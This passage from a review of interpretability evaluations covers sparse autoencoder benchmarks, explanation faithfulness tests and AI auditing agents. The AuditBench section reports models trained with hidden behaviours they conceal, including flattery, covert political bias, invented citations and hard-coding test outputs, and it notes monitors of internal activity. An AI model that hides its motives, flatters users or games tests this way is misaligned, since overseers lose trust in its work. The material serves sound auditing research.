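| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single control matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. In the significance tests that Korznikov and colleagues ran across layers, models and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

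Two of the controls are also only partly random, because their encoder is trained. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and automated interpretation and sparse probing depend only on that. With a random encoder, only about 30% of BatchTopK's features had an interpretation score above 0.7, and its probing score of 0.638 was no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing the same layer's neurons directly.

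The soft-frozen control also leaves room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Good editing with soft-frozen directions therefore doesn't rule out that the autoencoder learned something real, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of closely matching a given concept. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.681, but it still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a concept.

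Despite these objections, an editing score of 0.72 is poor evidence that an autoencoder found the right directions, because one whose directions are mostly random can score 0.73. On a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing test hardly distinguished them.

TopK's controls also came close to the trained version on real activity. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup. This conclusion is too strong, because the tests on real activity don't measure recovery. TopK may still have recovered more real features than the other designs.

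Another possible defence is that several features might represent a concept together, so testing features one at a time is unfair. When Korznikov and colleagues probed five features at once, the trained autoencoders beat the best controls by 3.0% to 7.9%, a lead the researchers consider too small to support this defence. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that developers of new designs report how far those designs beat such controls.

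### Explaining a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers of similar size, and trained sparse autoencoders on these randomised models. In many settings, the features had automated interpretation scores similar to those from the trained models. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

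A random model can have interpretable features because its activity still depends on the text. If each word always enters the model as the same list of numbers, some information about which word it was survives the random layers, and a feature can respond to one particular word. A label such as "the word 'river'" would then predict the feature's activity very well. Heap and colleagues checked this with another control, in which a word got a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. Interpretation scores for this control were close to chance.

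The autoencoder may therefore describe the random model correctly, just as a heatmap of an untrained network can correctly mark a handwritten digit, but a high score is not evidence that the model has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues could better distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, where the researchers expected more abstract features. In random models, the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

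### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark he had helped develop. He repeated the tests on the same autoencoder, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with known answers on artificial data.

SCR and TPP did badly. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Even at the standard setting of ten features, SCR fell during training for two of four autoencoders. On the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the correct features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

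This weakens one of SAEBench's main findings, since SCR and TPP are two of the five tests on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best. These autoencoders also had a large advantage on absorption, a test Chanin did not audit.

The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully. Chanin calculated how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five repeats of the test, the threshold is

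$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a single run of the original probing test could not reliably detect the 0.03 gap between the trained autoencoder and its best random control. A 0.02 improvement reported from one run of that test is therefore no evidence of a better design.

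The repeats all used one finished autoencoder, so a difference above the threshold may still be due to luck in training. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On several tests, including the original sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best in each round of training. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 measures. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes.

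The tests' rankings were also less correlated when the autoencoders were similar. The average correlation was 0.44 for four deliberately different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. A developer who tried enough tests could therefore probably find one that favoured any given variant.

Most new designs are small modifications of earlier ones, and the tests are weakest at comparing such similar designs. To show that a modification helps, researchers would need to train both versions several times and find a gap in scores larger than the variation between runs. Even then, they would have shown an improvement only in what the test measures. Chanin could not check automated interpretation or RAVEL against known answers because the artificial data contain no language. A small but repeatable gain on either could therefore still come from something other than better features.

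## Tests in which an AI system uses the explanation

The scores for sparse autoencoders don't show whether having the features would help someone learn more about a model. Several research groups now test this directly. They give an AI system an explanation tool and a task about another model, then measure the uplift, which is the gain in success over the same system working without the tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a related change at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

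Researchers use AI systems for these tests partly because human testers are scarce. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that human auditors cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh every time, and theirs carried out more than 11,000 investigations. Developers may also use such agents to examine new models before release, in which case the agent is the intended user of the explanation method.

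### Predicting answers to related questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. They call the quality they measure counterfactual simulatability, meaning how far an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were changed. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The test has four steps:

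1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. A reader decides which answer the explanation implies for each question, or that it implies none.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the experimenter compares its answers with the reader's.

Let $C$ be the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the implied answer to question $x'$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer. The main score is the share of correct predictions:

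$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = M(x')\big]$$

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C$. An explanation that mentions all meat covers more varied questions than one that mentions only pork.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to answer yes to the second question.

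On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were, although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

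Precision alone doesn't measure uplift, because the test doesn't compare predictions made with and without explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so a predictor might have guessed their answers nearly as well from general knowledge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adds this comparison with a before-and-after design like Hase and Bansal's, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does the same with both people and language models as predictors.

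### Hints planted in the prompt

Another common test checks whether a model's explanation mentions a cause that the experimenter planted. The experimenter adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and runs the model with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. This test requires a known cause, whereas counterfactual simulatability only checks whether the explanation leads to correct predictions.

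In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran planted-hint tests on two open models. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, mentioned the hint for 38% of the multiple-choice questions where the hint had affected its answer. In a second version, users asked for a verdict on a personal quarrel and added their own opinion. The model never mentioned the opinion, even when it had changed the verdict.

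Mentioning the hint is not enough for a good score, since the hint sometimes agrees with what the model would have answered anyway. When Claude Opus 4.8 explained the verdicts on the quarrels, it attributed every verdict to the user's opinion. It was therefore right only in the cases where the opinion mattered, which is no better than guessing.

Tests with planted hints are also narrow, with one known cue and one expected effect. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

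### Causes of ordinary mistakes

To get more varied cases, Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses to user conversations, most of them real. One user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to explain an animation script. The script had a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses.

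An investigator agent, Claude Opus 4.6, then edited the prompt to find the cause of the error. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error still occurred in about 57% of responses. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the rate only to 73%. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggest instead of the arithmetic.

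The investigator ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments for each behaviour. Each experiment changed the prompt, drew 30 new responses, and had a separate language model count how many showed the behaviour. An investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, cheap enough to collect thousands.

Karvonen and colleagues took the correct answers only from the measured results, because many of the investigator's explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they took up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the frequency by 50 points or more, labelled it false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out claims in between. With 30 responses on each side of the comparison, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 or 15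 points, but hardly ever one of 50.

The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because the investigator had thought the edit behind each one was worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims if the cause was vague, if the result did not recur when another agent repeated the edit, or if the edit changed several things at once. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

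### Three tools that read internal activity

The predictor (Claude Opus 4.8) is given the conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the comparison condition it has only this information, while in the other conditions it can also use one tool up to five times.

One tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The predictor picks a stretch of the conversation and asks the oracle in ordinary words about the activity there. Another tool is a sparse autoencoder, which returns the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a short label for each.

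The natural-language autoencoder, the third tool, writes a description of the activity at a token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two language models. The first turns the activity $h$ into a text $z$, and the second, $R$, tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training minimises the average error:

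$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language summary of the work, explains why the method is indirect. Nobody knows what the activity encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, and the developers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction of the activity. These tools score between 0.6 and 0.8 on explained variance, a measure also used for sparse autoencoders. Their descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a tool might name a king whom the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right.

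Reconstruction is weak evidence that the descriptions are true. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally starts from a language model's guesses about what matters in each text. The experimenters trained one autoencoder from such guesses and another from deliberately false ones. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But when a language model checked the autoencoders' statements against the texts, it judged more than 92% of the first one's statements and 99.3% of the second one's implausible.

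One possible reason is that both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which is the part of the description that matters most for rebuilding the activity. The experiment used little training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained considerably more accurate descriptions for a much larger model. Even so, a tool can do well on the score it was trained on when most of what it writes is false. Similarly, sparse autoencoders with partly random directions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

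### No uplift over reading the conversation

None of the three tools improved the predictions. The table shows how Opus and two other predictors scored on the claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
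|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The differences were negligible for Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini did clearly worse with either autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to overturn the result. They varied the number of tool calls and of tokens per call, which changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, always with a margin of error that included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, improve the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims without the quality filters. No tool gave uplift in any of these tests.

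The tools reversed the predictor's answer on roughly 8% to 16% of claims, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to fill in the name of a channel on Twitch, a video streaming site, and wrote "xqc". The user had not mentioned this name. It appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from writing it. From the conversation alone, the predictor gave the right answer a probability of 0.56. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that the name came from Gemma rather than the prompt and lowered the probability to 0.32.

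The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's output for statements that one caused the other. It found them for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token of the conversation, rather than only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues turned up for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding them to the predictions made from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001, so they seem to repeat what a careful reader of the conversation could already see.

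A possible defence of these tools is that they are meant for suggesting explanations, not for deciding between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to older models without naming the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the defence only slightly, because there were just four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included.

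### Asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims to train models to predict their own behaviour. After responding, each model received a claim about an edit and learned to answer yes or no. On new claims, the trained models did almost as well as Opus did when reading the same conversation. They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of their training.

A model that predicts its own behaviour might be using knowledge of its internal workings, or it might only have learned from the training examples how it tends to behave. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did, so there was no sign that either used private knowledge of its own workings. An earlier study by Li and colleagues, which used planted hints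 and the same two models, did find that models had an advantage in predicting themselves. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what it does. One user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and, in its reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

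### Finding planted behaviours

AuditBench, published in February 2026, reports mixed results for internal tools, though more favourable ones than the study of natural behaviours published six months later. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. The behaviours include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways.

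Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine models using 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each configuration. In each attempt, it made ten guesses about the model's behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and the next two to 53.2% and 51.6%. Each of the three has a second language model prepare a varied batch of inputs, and returns the results together. None of them uses the internals of the model being studied. When the agent had to prepare the inputs itself, the same three techniques did not raise its success rate, which was between 34.5% and 35.0%.

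Five tools, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, used the model's internal activity. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but the best tool without internal access reached 86.6%. The internal tools made almost no difference on the comparable models that had learned from example conversations. On the two harder groups, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

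Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group as a whole, but they helped in some cases. On one of the easier models with a bias against regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found it in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the tools without internal access.

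### Good tools that do not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools with a quicker test, which checked whether a tool's output contained information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. Similarly, in studies with people, heatmaps with better formal scores did not lead to better predictions.

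The agent sometimes barely used a tool. In two thirds of the investigations that offered one of the techniques without prepared inputs, the agent never tried that technique. This helps explain why preparing the inputs automatically made such a difference.

A tool can also distract the agent from work it would otherwise do well. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped with some behaviours, but overall success fell to 30.9%. Another tool altered the model's activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often confessed to faults it did not have, and success fell to 22.3%.

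The agent could fail to draw the right conclusion even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the predictors in the study of natural behaviours were much stronger and also gained nothing.

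### Planted and natural behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues attribute their negative result to the difference between planted and natural behaviours. Narrow training can leave a trace in the model that is unrelated to the current conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can find the word by looking for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the prompt. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". An investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports those names, because the investigator can already see them and needs to know that they caused the error.

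This account fits another result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural-language autoencoders to agents investigating one deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the root cause more often than agents without the autoencoders. The account fits AuditBench less well. Researchers had planted behaviours in its models, but the internal tools helped on only one group of models, and sparse autoencoders hardly helped on any. The usefulness of internal tools seems to depend as much on how researchers plant a behaviour as on whether they plant one.

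The two tests also set different tasks. In AuditBench, the agent has to find an unknown behaviour among almost unlimited possibilities, so a vague hint about the topic can be valuable. In the other test, the predictor already knows the behaviour and the suspected cause, and has to judge whether they are connected. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of using planted behaviours, researchers could ask predictors whether a planted behaviour is connected to a suspected cause, or have agents search for natural behaviours.

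### What the read-only rule excludes

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's internal activity but not change anything. They determine the correct label for each claim by editing the prompt and counting the responses, so a predictor that could edit the prompt could get the answer by running the same experiment. A predictor that could change the internal activity could run nearly the same experiment.

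The rule is reasonable for this test, but it excludes methods that alter the model's activity, such as causal editing, and these are the best suited to finding causes. Natural-language autoencoders can also be used to alter activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description that suggested Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed it to suggest "mouse", and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. The negative result therefore applies only to reading activity with these three tools, not to interpretability as a whole. The highest achievable score under the rule is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

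Anyone with access to a model can try an edit, so success on this test would have no direct use. Karvonen and colleagues intend it as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and did not say so. They see failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. This is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because a language model found every cause in the test by reading and editing prompts, so another language model has a good chance of guessing them from the text. Tools that examine a model's internals have more to offer when the text contains no clues to the cause.

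Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its researchers worry that they will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

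### Whether an AI reader can stand in for a person

Chen and colleagues tested how well a language model could replace their human readers, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50), while GPT-3.5 did worse (0.34). On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another, but both figures were below 0.3, so matching people doesn't show much.

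This check also covers only what an explanation implies, which is largely a matter of logic. It does not show that people and AI systems gain equally from an explanation, and the study of natural behaviours gives a reason to doubt that they do. In that study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations of their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models of different ability. The weakest models predicted better with the explanations, and the strongest predicted worse. The strong models already predicted well from the conversation, and the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

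A tool that gives Opus no uplift might still help a person who would struggle to read a long conversation about code. It might also mislead that person more than it misleads Opus, because the person would be less able to notice the mistakes. Conversely, a tool can help an AI system but not a person, since an AI system can read 160 lists of features without getting tired and a person probably cannot. When an AI agent will do the auditing, these tests measure the real use, and they are close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. When the explanations are for a doctor or a loan applicant, the tests are at best a cheap way to decide which ones to try on people.
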